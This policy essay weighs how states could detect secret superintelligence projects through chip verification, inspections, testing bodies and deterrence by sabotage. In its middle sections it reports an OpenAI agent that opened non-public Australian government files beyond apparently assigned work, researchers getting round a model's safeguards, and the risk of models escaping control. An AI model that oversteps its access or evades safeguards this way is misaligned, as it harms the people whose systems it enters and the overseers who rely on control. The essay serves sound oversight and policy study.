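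Features inside the chips could be more exact. A chip could start only with approved software, then sign a record of the code and data it used. Several chip companies already sell or plan versions of this technology, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But these features have often failed, and a rival state would attack them much harder than an ordinary customer would. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke one of Intel's security modules with a laptop in 2020. If the flaws were in the hardware, replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

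Each side would also suspect the other of building in a secret weakness. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest passing everything through two security processors, one made by each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ. They would also test about one finished device in every 1,000. If someone had tampered with n devices, the chance of testing at least one of them would be

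1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

Random testing would have a 63 per cent chance of detecting tampering if 1,000 devices were compromised, but less than a 10 per cent chance if 100 were. It would therefore be fairly good at exposing a plan to misuse a whole data centre, but very poor at stopping a thief, who might need only one compromised device to extract a model.

Estimates of when such hardware could be ready depend on how secure it must be. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought developers could probably design and test one device within two years and then add it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues cited an estimate of two to five years for features built into chips that could withstand attacks by a competent state, and they knew of no significant progress since that estimate appeared. Less secure versions might take only months. Limited funding has been one constraint. Research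 grants for one leading approach totaled $4.1 million in 2024, whereas the 10,000 chips at the suspected site would cost about $300 million.

A much simpler measure may be useful sooner. Chips must exchange far more data to train a model than to answer users' questions. If the host says it is only serving customers, inspectors could ask it to divide the chips into small groups joined by slow cables. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. An honest host would lose little, so a refusal would be informative. But slow cables would not stop AI systems from doing research, because much of that work consists of running existing models.

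None of these methods would show how close the model was to ASI. Inspectors could test the model inside the trusted cluster, but they would face the usual difficulties of testing.

### Talking to the staff

Interviews are most useful after the technical checks, when inspectors have particular discrepancies to ask about. If the power records show heavy use over a weekend that the operator did not declare, inspectors can ask each technician separately who was working. They should also talk to cleaners, security guards and the company that installed the cooling, who have less reason to rehearse a story. Both sides could agree beforehand on limits to the questions to protect commercial secrets.

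Inspectors of chemical plants already have a treaty right to interview staff. The agency would need a rival state's consent to interview staff at an AI site there, although it could speak to former employees who had moved abroad. Even if the state consented, employees might fear punishment, especially with a government representative in the room.

Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but researchers disagree about whether to develop them. Scher includes them among his options because even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend them because governments could abuse them. The case for caution is stronger at present, since scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. An unreliable machine could easily raise a new false alarm while inspectors were still trying to resolve the first.

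### Limits on research

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would restrict both compute and research into better training methods. Such research would be much harder to find than a large training run.

Scher cites a study of the technical innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with fewer than eight H100s. In terms of total computation, about half had needed less than 10^21 operations, which eight H100s could perform in about four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. The draft agreement wouldn't require anyone to declare one, because its reporting requirement starts above 16 H100s.

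There are also reasons for optimism. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so ambitious researchers would eventually need more chips and become easier to notice. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier of AI today. Scher expects a legal ban to cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, because companies and investors would mostly obey, but he calls this figure speculative.

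He lists 28 measures that might help enforce a ban. Eight are aimed at secret projects and 12 at organisations that have declared themselves. For secret projects, he expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be most effective. For declared organisations, he favours automated checks, in which AI systems read code and monitor what people ask other AI systems to do. Only suspicious cases would go to a human inspector. The checking system would have to resist manipulation.

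Another of his proposals could reveal that a secret laboratory exists even if nobody finds the site. A group that had discovered a better training method on a few hidden chips would want to use it on a large cluster, and inspectors would be monitoring nearly all large clusters under an agreement. They could review the code for every large training run and look for methods that nobody had published or declared. This would fail if the group had a large hidden cluster of its own.

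Inspectors could also test new models for unexplained improvements. If everyone had stopped increasing compute and doing the banned research, models should not be getting much better. But nobody can accurately predict how good a model will be from what went into it, so Scher treats a surprising result as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

Human sources would become less useful if AI did most of the research. A hidden project would then need chips but few experts, leaving fewer people to recruit, interview or protect as whistleblowers. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for this reason. People were still directing the work at Anthropic when METR assessed the company in late 2026, so human sources should remain useful for some time. A programme that intends to rely on them should start recruiting now.

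### What the finding would say

Suppose that the rival eventually lets inspectors into the suspected site. They match most of the missing serial numbers, find training code that the operator had not declared, and test a model that is good at programming but unremarkable otherwise. The agency might then conclude that:

- there is a 95 per cent chance that the site holds the missing chips
- if it does, there is an 80 per cent chance that a secret project is using them to develop AI
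- if there is such a project, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is close to ASI

Multiplying the first two figures gives a 76 per cent chance of a secret AI project, up from 30 per cent at the start. Multiplying all three gives only about an 8 per cent chance of a secret project that is close to ASI. A minister told that the agency had "confirmed the site" could easily miss the difference.

The agency should therefore put its standard of proof in writing before a case arises. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires only "credible evidence" before an attack, a phrase that officials could interpret very differently in a crisis. Baker and colleagues give 90 per cent confidence as an example of what a verifier might consider sufficient. Any such number has to refer to a particular claim, because 90 per cent confidence that a building contains chips would not justify sabotage.

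Under a good standard, analysts would give a probability for each claim, say which sources were independent, record any dissent and name the evidence that would change their minds. They would also say how much evidence lay behind each probability, since "50 per cent" could reflect months of conflicting reports or almost no information. Ministers would decide separately, and in advance, how much certainty each response required. If the same people estimated the probability and set the requirement, they could adjust either one to justify a decision they had already made.

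### People, computers and legal powers

The programme would need AI specialists with security clearance, because an ordinary intelligence officer could not tell whether a page of stolen code contained a new training method or a routine one. It would also need experts in computer security, the field that Baker and colleagues consider most useful for developing verification. Such experts are scarce. One academic interviewed by Baker's team estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. AI companies want many of the same people and can usually pay more, so a government might have to clear some outside experts in advance and call on them when it had a case.

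Those specialists would need secure computers to examine stolen code and run captured or borrowed models. The computers should have no connection to outside networks, to protect the evidence and to contain a model that might try to escape. The programme would need enough chips to run a frontier model under favourable conditions, to avoid underestimating what it can do.

A state would also need legal authority to search for chips at home. Scher and colleagues list several powers it could use, such as making owners report every cluster above 16 H100s, examining distributors' sales records and interviewing technicians who build data centres. The government could also station inspectors at the largest sites, as the United States does at its nuclear power plants. Courts or an independent body should be able to review these powers, because officials could use them to obtain trade secrets or put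 pressure on critics.

With these powers, the programme could practise on domestic data centres. One team would hide an undeclared training run among ordinary commercial work, and another would try to find it, first using only outside information and then with full access. Repeating the exercise many times would show how often analysts accused an innocent operator and how much each extra degree of access improved their judgement.

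## What a state gains by not relying on companies and allies

Governments learn most of what they know about frontier models from the companies that build them. The companies usually share this information voluntarily, and their home government can tell them to stop. Two events in 2026 show the risks of this dependence. In June the United States made Anthropic cut off foreigners' access to its strongest models, and in September OpenAI told Australia that one of its agents had opened government files twelve weeks earlier. A national detection programme would have helped with part of each problem, but other measures would probably have helped more.

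### What governments learn now

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, probably sees more unreleased models than any other public body outside the United States. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates them. Developers give it access under voluntary agreements, and it looks mainly for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards.

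In June 2026 the institute had recently tested two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They share the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that make it suitable for the public, while only selected organisations can use Mythos. Anthropic said that the institute, US agencies and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards (Verdict, *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*). In a House of Lords debate, one peer said the institute had found ways around the safeguards and Anthropic had released the model anyway (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The minister did not dispute this, nor did she take up the peer's suggestion that the institute should have the power to delay a launch.

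The institute is not looking for ASI. Peter Kyle, then the responsible minister, came close to the subject in a 2025 letter when he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves". Tests for such risks would help a detection programme, but developers generally submit models they are about to release, not those they keep for their own research.

The American testing body is much smaller. It belongs to the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. It has no permanent head, and its officials have recently had to report informally to the White House, which some critics fear could alter or suppress its findings. It has also stopped publishing its research, which allies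 could previously read for free.

The European Union relies less on goodwill. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU, evaluate the models itself if the documents are not enough, and fine companies that refuse. It could make its first binding requests in August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents, and the law's code of practice lists loss of control as one of those risks. These powers are the strongest that any government without a leading developer has in law over American companies, but they depend on the size of the European market and may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

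### The Super Intelligence Force and the Pentagon committee

The mandate of the US Super Intelligence Force is less promising for this purpose than its name. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the force, which reports to the president and his chief of staff. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October 2026. Its report is due 120 days later, in about mid-February 2027. The force also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

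According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the 120-day report will also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. The charter proposes examining whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and a vice chair of the Force, will build a system for such reports.

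None of this is a search for ASI. The reporting system could become part of one, because a company that had to report every model that escaped its controls would reveal something about what its unreleased models could do. Clayton could also ask intelligence agencies to look for foreign projects. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that the agencies have sought a larger role in evaluating models. But Clayton has emphasized winning, telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", as quoted in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

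The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee comes closer. Congress required the department to create it under the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. Its members, who are senior officials, must study technologies that could lead to AGI, assess adversaries' progress and propose policy for systems more advanced than today's. Their report to Congress is due by the end of January 2027. The committee's mandate is to forecast and plan for AGI. It lacks the collectors and analysts needed to keep a standing watch on particular projects, although its report could recommend them.

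| Body | Main source of information | Does it look for ASI? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Developers, by voluntary agreement | No, but it tests for some relevant abilities |
| CAISSI | Developers, by voluntary agreement | No |
| European Commission | Developers, by law | No, but it can ask how they assess loss of control |
| Super Intelligence Force | Federal agencies, advisers and a planned reporting system | No |
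| AI Futures Steering Committee | Defence Department analysis | Partly, through its study of paths to AGI |
| Justice Department task force | Investigations and prosecutions | No |

The last of these, the DOJ's Super Intelligence Task Force, became public in November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its purpose as coordinating law enforcement and protecting American technology from misuse. The task force might discover a foreign theft of model weights, and that information would be valuable to a detection programme, but it would emerge only as a by-product of a criminal case.

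### The June restriction

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national", including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. The legal analysis *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) describes the order's legal basis as novel because the department treated the mere use of a model as an export.

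At least one ally lost access. Australian security agencies had been using a preview of Mythos for only two weeks when the order came. Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI* reported in early July that they still did not have it back, although a group of American organisations did. Whether Britain's institute also lost access is less clear. It had finished its tests before the launch, and on 16 June the minister told the Lords that both models were unavailable worldwide, without saying whether the institute was an exception. Given the wording of the order, it probably was not, but no public statement confirms this.

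A national programme would not have given either country the models, and even a team with excellent staff and its own computers needs models to test. Such a team would have kept its earlier results, which were considerable in Britain's case, and could have continued to study other companies' models, but it could not have checked whether Anthropic's new safeguards worked.

An exemption for allied testers would have been much more useful. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the Mythos restriction, so it could presumably have exempted a British or Australian agency too. A government that wants reliable access should try to get such an exemption in writing before the next dispute.

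The United States, by contrast, acted after another American company, Amazon, found a way around Fable's safeguards. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that Amazon's researchers had used the method to find software flaws and produce code that exploited them. Anthropic replied that most of its models could find the same flaw, and that the method did not unlock abilities unique to Mythos. Officials therefore had to judge between conflicting assessments from two companies with commercial interests.

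A strong testing body could have helped by trying the method on Fable and then giving the same task to several public models without the method. If the public models had done equally well, officials would have had little reason to withdraw Fable worldwide. If Fable alone had succeeded, officials could have defended the order with their own evidence. The United States had the legal power to stop the model but seems to have had too little capacity to judge quickly whether it should.

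The restriction did lead Anthropic to promise the US government earlier access to models that might affect national security, as well as information about misuse. US allies had no comparable power over Anthropic and received no such promise.

### Britain's access in the autumn

Britain ran into difficulty again on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The institute said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had the model. But OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

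Three weeks later the problem spread to OpenAI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a report that the White House had asked both companies to keep their latest models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. By 12 October the administration had changed its mind, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that the institute was testing the newest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list every model. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express) reports that, when asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed" about it.

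Losing access for a few weeks could matter a great deal in an intelligence explosion, though it matters little when AI is progressing at its usual pace. A gap as long as June's would take up almost two-thirds of a month-long takeoff, and the United States might be most inclined to restrict access then.

Some British politicians want to build more technology at home. In July a House of Commons committee warned that the country "may not be able to count even on its allies" for technology, according to the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026). In the Lords debate, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, proposed training a British model for millions of pounds. A model that cheap would be far behind the frontier, so testing it would reveal little about how close anyone was to ASI. But training it would give the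 government people who had built a large model, whom companies would find harder to mislead.

The British government prefers to gain leverage. It is investing £1.6 billion in domestic AI, including £1.1 billion for hardware, in the hope of making things other countries cannot do without. If this works, Britain could bargain for access. This is a slow and uncertain way to get information, but a purely British testing programme would not fix the main weakness.

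### The Medicare files

On 18 June 2026, while Anthropic's models were still switched off, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later.

The best evidence available to Australia was probably in the portal's access logs. A security team that checked them for automated behaviour, such as a visitor requesting pages faster than a person could or trying many addresses in order, might have noticed the intrusion within days. A detection programme could have given that team a reason to check, since in 2026 British testers and the developers were publishing examples of agents exceeding their instructions.

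The team would still have struggled to explain what it found. An AI agent that opens a file can leave much the same trace as a criminal using an ordinary program. Only OpenAI had the agent's instructions and a record of its actions before and afterwards, which would show whether it had departed from its assigned task or someone had told it to open the file. Australia would have needed the company's help to learn whether this was an accident, a crime or an early sign of a system escaping control.

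A legal duty to report would therefore have been cheaper and probably more effective. If companies had to tell a government within 72 hours of discovering that their agent had entered its systems, Australia might have known in June. The duty would have saved less time if OpenAI discovered the access late, so companies should also have a duty to monitor their agents. Australia would need its own law, because the reporting system planned by the Super Intelligence Force would inform the US government, which would then decide what to tell Australia.

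Opening a poorly protected file takes no superhuman ability, so the incident is not evidence that ASI is near, but it is still a useful test of a warning system. If a government learns about an agent in its own computers only after 84 days, it should not expect to hear promptly about a model in someone else's laboratory.

### What an ally's silence is worth

A state that depends on an ally also has to decide what it means when the ally reports nothing. The ally may have found nothing, or it may have found something and kept it secret. Let s be the chance that the ally passes on an alarm. With p, d and f standing, as before, for the prior, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, the chance that a rival is close to ASI after the ally has stayed silent is

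p(1 − sd) ÷ (p(1 − sd) + (1 − p)(1 − sf))

In the earlier invented example (p = 2 per cent, d = 90 per cent, f = 5 per cent), hearing no alarm from an ally that shares every alarm lowers the estimated chance of a superintelligence from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. If the ally shares only half of its alarms, hearing none lowers the estimate to just 1.1 per cent.

A modest national programme can recover part of this loss. Suppose its analysts would catch only half of real cases, with the same 5 per cent false-alarm rate as the ally, and their mistakes are independent of the ally's. If they also find nothing, the chance of a real case falls from 1.1 to 0.6 per cent. Pooling evidence with other middle powers would help in the same way, provided each had some sources of its own.

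### Three sizes of programme

A small analytic cell could work entirely from public data, following known data centres, estimating chip supplies, reading technical papers and testing every new public model. With 20 people at an assumed $250,000 each, it would cost $5 million a year in salaries and overheads. METR, which has only about 30 staff, ran an experiment on the cost of AI research that used at most $10,000 a run. Running it five times on each of six new models would cost no more than $300,000.

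The cell would mainly help the government question what others told it. When a company announced that superintelligence was arriving, ministers could consult someone with no financial stake in the company. But the cell would not see any model before its release, and would probably miss any site that nobody had mentioned in public.

A middle power could add a larger testing team, commercial satellite images and experts with security clearance. The testing team might cost about as much as the British institute, which has a budget of roughly $80 million a year and, by its own count, more than 100 technical staff. Canada announced a smaller sum for its AI safety institute in 2024, C$50 million over five years. Such a team could learn a lot from unreleased models, but only from those that developers and the US government let it see. It would see almost nothing of the work inside Chinese laboratories.

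A great power could use its whole intelligence system to look for ASI. The United States spent $76.5 billion on its National Intelligence Program in fiscal year 2024, nearly all of it on other subjects. A thousandth of that sum would roughly match the British institute's budget. The extra cost could therefore be fairly small for a state that already has satellites, intercepts and agents, but enormous for one that would have to build these capabilities.

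| Programme | What it adds | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Small analytic cell | Independent reading of public data, tests of released models | Unreleased models, unknown sites, what known sites compute |
| Middle power's testing and imagery team | Some models before release, closer study of suspected sites | Models that others withhold, internal research models, most Chinese work |
| Great power's full collection | Intercepts, agents and stolen files abroad, legal access at home | A small project with loyal staff and isolated computers, or how close an untested model is to ASI |

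The first few million dollars probably bring the largest return, because a government with no analysts cannot tell a good warning from a bad one. Spending beyond that is worth less to a country that could lose its access in an evening, unless it also obtains legal powers like the EU's or a firm promise from Washington. A small country may find legal powers hard to use, since a developer could leave its market more easily than Europe's.

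A middle power could try to close the remaining gap by spying on American companies. This might reveal an internal model that no developer would have shown to the state's testers. But it would also endanger the voluntary access those testers depend on, and the much larger flow of intelligence that close allies receive from the United States on other subjects. Britain and Australia would have a lot to lose. A country that already receives little from Washington might be more willing to take the risk.

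## How detection affects stability between rival states

Good intelligence about a rival's AI could keep a state from attacking by mistake, but it could also help it judge when an attack is worthwhile and where to aim it. Most of the debate about these two effects concerns Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed system of deterrence by sabotage.

### MAIM step by step

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang start from a fear that they expect every great power to share. A rival that built ASI and controlled it might soon have weapons nobody could resist, and a rival that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Either way, they think, a state that could stop the project would not sit and wait. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer the proposal's critics and fill in some of the details. Deterrence would work roughly like this:

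1. Each state watches its rivals' most advanced AI projects.
2. It judges whether one of them has crossed a red line. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without people.
3. It warns the rival and starts with mild sabotage, such as spoiling a training run.
4. If the rival carries on, it climbs an escalation ladder that could end with missiles aimed at data centres.
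5. Rivals who expect all this do not try for sole control, and come to prefer agreed limits and inspections.

Every step depends on detection, but the kind varies. For the second step, a state has to judge capability. For the third and fourth, it has to know where the machines are and, afterwards, whether the sabotage worked. The fifth depends on what the rival believes about everyone else's intelligence services.

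The second step could be especially hard. When METR assessed Anthropic in late 2026, the company had not crossed this red line, because people were still directing the research. A foreign agency with a few intercepted messages might have concluded that it had.

Delaney, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates how likely MAIM is to happen in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He assumes for simplicity that the United States is ahead and China is making the threats. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that China expects an American ASI to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China then takes action that delays American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States then backs down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. These are one researcher's guesses, and raising each to 80 per cent would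 double the result.

Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American laboratories closely. But he notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models lead to superintelligence, so China might watch the right project and still miss the danger. American analysts made a similar mistake about the Soviet bomb.

### The critics and the replies

In an early critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr restates the main points in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The researchers argued that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting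 a war. A state that reached ASI before being attacked could block the attack, which gives it a reason to hurry. Because neither side would know when the critical moment had come, each would study the other with near paranoia.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming, knows who is responsible, and can count on being able to hit back. AI development has no equally clear event, because a leading state could approach ASI in small steps, none large enough to justify a response. Sabotage might fail, or the developer might move its training somewhere else. Sabotage could also be very dangerous for the state attempting it, because the 2018 US nuclear posture review said that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response.

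Hendrycks and Khoja object to the nuclear comparison because MAIM works by disabling a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme, rather than by punishing an attack afterwards. It therefore needs neither a surviving arsenal nor proof of who carried out the sabotage. They also say that red lines don't have to be exact. American generals have never specified how bad a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. If verbal warnings fail, mild sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far.

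The last of these replies is hard to reconcile with the claim that attribution is unnecessary. A sabotaged training run can look like an ordinary software fault. The developer would have to recognise the sabotage to take it as a warning, and would have to know whether China, Russia or a criminal gang was responsible to respond sensibly. The power grid is also an easy case, because the United States would notice a blackout. MIRI's definition of deterrence includes a clearly communicated red line, and a line is hard to communicate when neither side can see who has crossed it.

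Hendrycks and Khoja concede that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of war, but they blame the race to ASI, not MAIM. They argue that frightened states would attack on weak evidence even without MAIM, which at least offers warnings and gradual steps.

### When a state would attack

A simple model helps to show what these people disagree about. Suppose a state sabotages a rival's project whenever

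p × s × L > C

where p is how likely it thinks the rival is to be close to ASI, s is the chance that sabotage works, L is what it would lose if the rival succeeded, and C is the cost of acting, including any retaliation. The state attacks once p rises above C ÷ (s × L).

If L is 100 and C is 20 on an invented scale, and sabotage works half the time, the threshold is 20 ÷ 50, or 40 per cent. A state that thinks defeat would be four times as bad, so that L is 400, has a threshold of 10 per cent. In the earlier Bayesian example, a single alarm meant a 27 per cent chance that the rival was close. After such an alarm, the first state would keep watching and the second would attack, even though the rival would not be close in nearly three out of four such cases.

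The fear of losing can therefore do as much to start a war as the evidence. In the 2025 collection by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon argues that this fear is probably exaggerated. He doubts that even AGI could destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a single attack. Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off every network. Even a state with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear power. If Fearon is right, L has an upper limit for any state with nuclear weapons, at least while its rival controls its own AI. His argument is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons, or for anyone facing an ASI that has escaped.

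But a government acts on what it believes L to be. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that a state may attack to prevent a disarming strike that was never technically possible. A detection programme that identified a rival's capability without assessing what it could do might not reduce that fear.

The harm a state risks by acting, C, is just as uncertain. A reversible cyber operation seems to risk little. If C were 2 and the operation had a 20 per cent chance of working, the threshold with L at 100 would be only 10 per cent, so a state would begin mild sabotage on weak evidence. But a 1 per cent chance that the operation leads to a nuclear war, with a harm of 10,000 on the same scale, would add 100 to C. The state should then not act even if it is certain that the rival is close. Whether MAIM's escalation ladder is safe depends largely on such small probabilities, which nobody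 can measure.

The model also shows a weakness in the claim that MAIM only organises existing dangers. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to become more accepting of efforts to disrupt a rival's ASI project, so a state that sabotaged one would suffer less diplomatic damage. If this change cut C from 20 to 10, the first state's threshold would fall from 40 to 20 per cent, and one alarm would be enough to make it attack.

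### What better detection changes

The same improvement in detection can prevent attacks by one state and cause attacks by another. The table shows 1,000 hypothetical assessments using the detector from the earlier example, first alone and then with a second, independent detector of equal quality. An attack is "mistaken" if the rival was not close to ASI.

| State | With one detector | With two detectors |
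|---|---|---|
| Very frightened, threshold 10% | 67 attacks, 49 mistaken | About 19 attacks, 2 mistaken |
| Less frightened, threshold 40% | No attacks | About 19 attacks, 2 mistaken |

The second detector prevents 47 mistaken attacks by the frightened state, because when only one detector sounds an alarm, the chance that the rival is close is just 4 per cent. The calmer state would never have attacked on one alarm, but two alarms raise its confidence to 87 per cent and it attacks, nearly always correctly. Someone who considers sole control of ASI worse than a war might welcome that, but for anyone who thinks war is worse, better detection has made the calmer state more dangerous.

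Detection can also raise s, the chance that sabotage succeeds. Suppose the calmer state has had one alarm and believes there is a 27 per cent chance that the rival is close to superintelligence. Its agents then obtain plans of the rival's data centre that show the transformers and cooling pumps, which raises s from 50 to 80 per cent. The threshold for attacking drops to 25 per cent, so the state attacks, although it has learned nothing new about the rival's AI.

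This is a problem for a national programme, because satellites are much better at finding targets than at showing whether an attack would be justified. A state that wanted its programme to calm a crisis would spend more on understanding what a rival's AI can do than on mapping sites, and would keep the analysts who judge the danger separate from the officers who plan an attack. The rival could not easily confirm that it had taken these steps.

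Nobody expects a middle power such as Canada to bomb a data centre, so better Canadian detection would worry a superpower less than the same improvement in China or the United States.

### Showing restraint without exposing secrets

A state that is not building ASI would like its rivals to know that. It could let them inspect its laboratories, but inspectors who can confirm that a laboratory is not building ASI may also learn how it trains its models or how to disable it.

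Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND collection, explain why this is harder for AI than for nuclear technology. Nuclear facilities are distinctive and have few purposes, so inspectors can examine them without seeing much else. Civilian and military AI are often the same software running on the same machines, so an inspector checking either would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe say that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control.

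One proposal is for a cartel of leading states and companies to make military AI systems easy to distinguish from civilian ones, for instance by running them on different hardware or giving them watermarks that others could verify. Companies might join to win government contracts, to keep access to valuable markets, or because states would help them comply. This could reduce some false alarms, since a rival could tell a weapons system from a customer-service system. It would do less to reveal superintelligence, because a model that automates AI research is a civilian product until somebody uses it for something else, and it could become superintelligent while correctly watermarked as civilian.

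The danger from exposing targets persists even after a successful inspection. Inspectors might visit a data centre, find nothing wrong and leave with a good idea of its layout. The very frightened state would then believe it could disable the site nine times out of ten, so its threshold for attacking would fall from 10 per cent to 5.6 per cent. If a new report some years later put the chance of a secret project there at 8 per cent, that would be enough to lead to an attack, though it would not have been before the visit.

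Hosts can limit the damage with trusted clusters like those Baker and colleagues describe. Delaney lists some cruder measures for people who prefer MAIM to an American race for ASI. The United States could build data centres in remote places, away from military bases and hospitals, so that sabotage would kill fewer people. It could also stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, which is meant to keep out the best state hackers. Rivals could then see what American laboratories were doing and, if they decided to act, use a cyberattack instead of a missile.

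If a state leaves its AI developers poorly secured so that a rival can monitor them and be reassured, smaller states and skilled criminals could get in too, and anyone who stole a dangerous model might handle it less carefully than its developer. Inspectors with limited access would reassure the rival more safely, although a government would first have to agree to admit them.

Another contributor to the collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps, thinks the most dangerous time may be a long period before AGI when states have to guess about one another. She suggests that a fast, transparent race could be more stable than a slow, opaque one. Miles Brundage, by contrast, sees speed itself as the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's case is strongest where states become more transparent without speeding up, but competitors in a race have strong reasons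 to move fast and keep their work secret.

### Spying that doubles as theft

If a state cannot get access by agreement, it will probably spy, and the documents most useful for detection are often also useful for building AI. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports that in 2024 US prosecutors charged an engineer, Linwei Ding, with taking more than 500 confidential files about Google's AI supercomputers while secretly working for two Chinese start-ups. One document in the case included the line "We just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's system. Files like these could help an intelligence analyst judge how far ahead Google was, and could also help an engineer catch up.

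A more recent case shows that an arrest may reveal little about who wanted the information. On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. According to CNA's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*, the company had found a thumb-sized recorder plugged into a television in an executive conference room. The FBI's director said that Alfozan had wanted to capture conversations about "super intelligence technology". Alfozan was charged with intercepting oral communications and has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly obtained model weights, source code or customer data.

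At first the case seemed to have a possible link to a government. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that prosecutors wrote in a court filing about the engineer's frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to recruit him for an AI initiative at home. They left open whether he hoped to enrich himself, help a foreign government, or both. Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* (2026) adds that prosecutors did not say in the filing whether the royal had asked him to plant the device.

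By late November the link looked much weaker. Prosecutors told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. But they said they had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. On 24 November the judge granted him bail, saying "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The trial is due to begin on 20 January.

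Nobody has therefore shown that any state was involved, and the case should not count as an example of a government trying to detect ASI. It is still useful as a warning against retaliating too quickly. In mid-October the attorney general was already speaking of a serious threat to national security. Investigators had the suspect, his messages and his computer, but more than a month later they still could not connect him to a foreign government. If the United States had retaliated in October, it would have acted on a connection for which its own prosecutors had no evidence. In a MAIM crisis, officials might have to decide within days whether to retaliate, when the suspect has already left the country.

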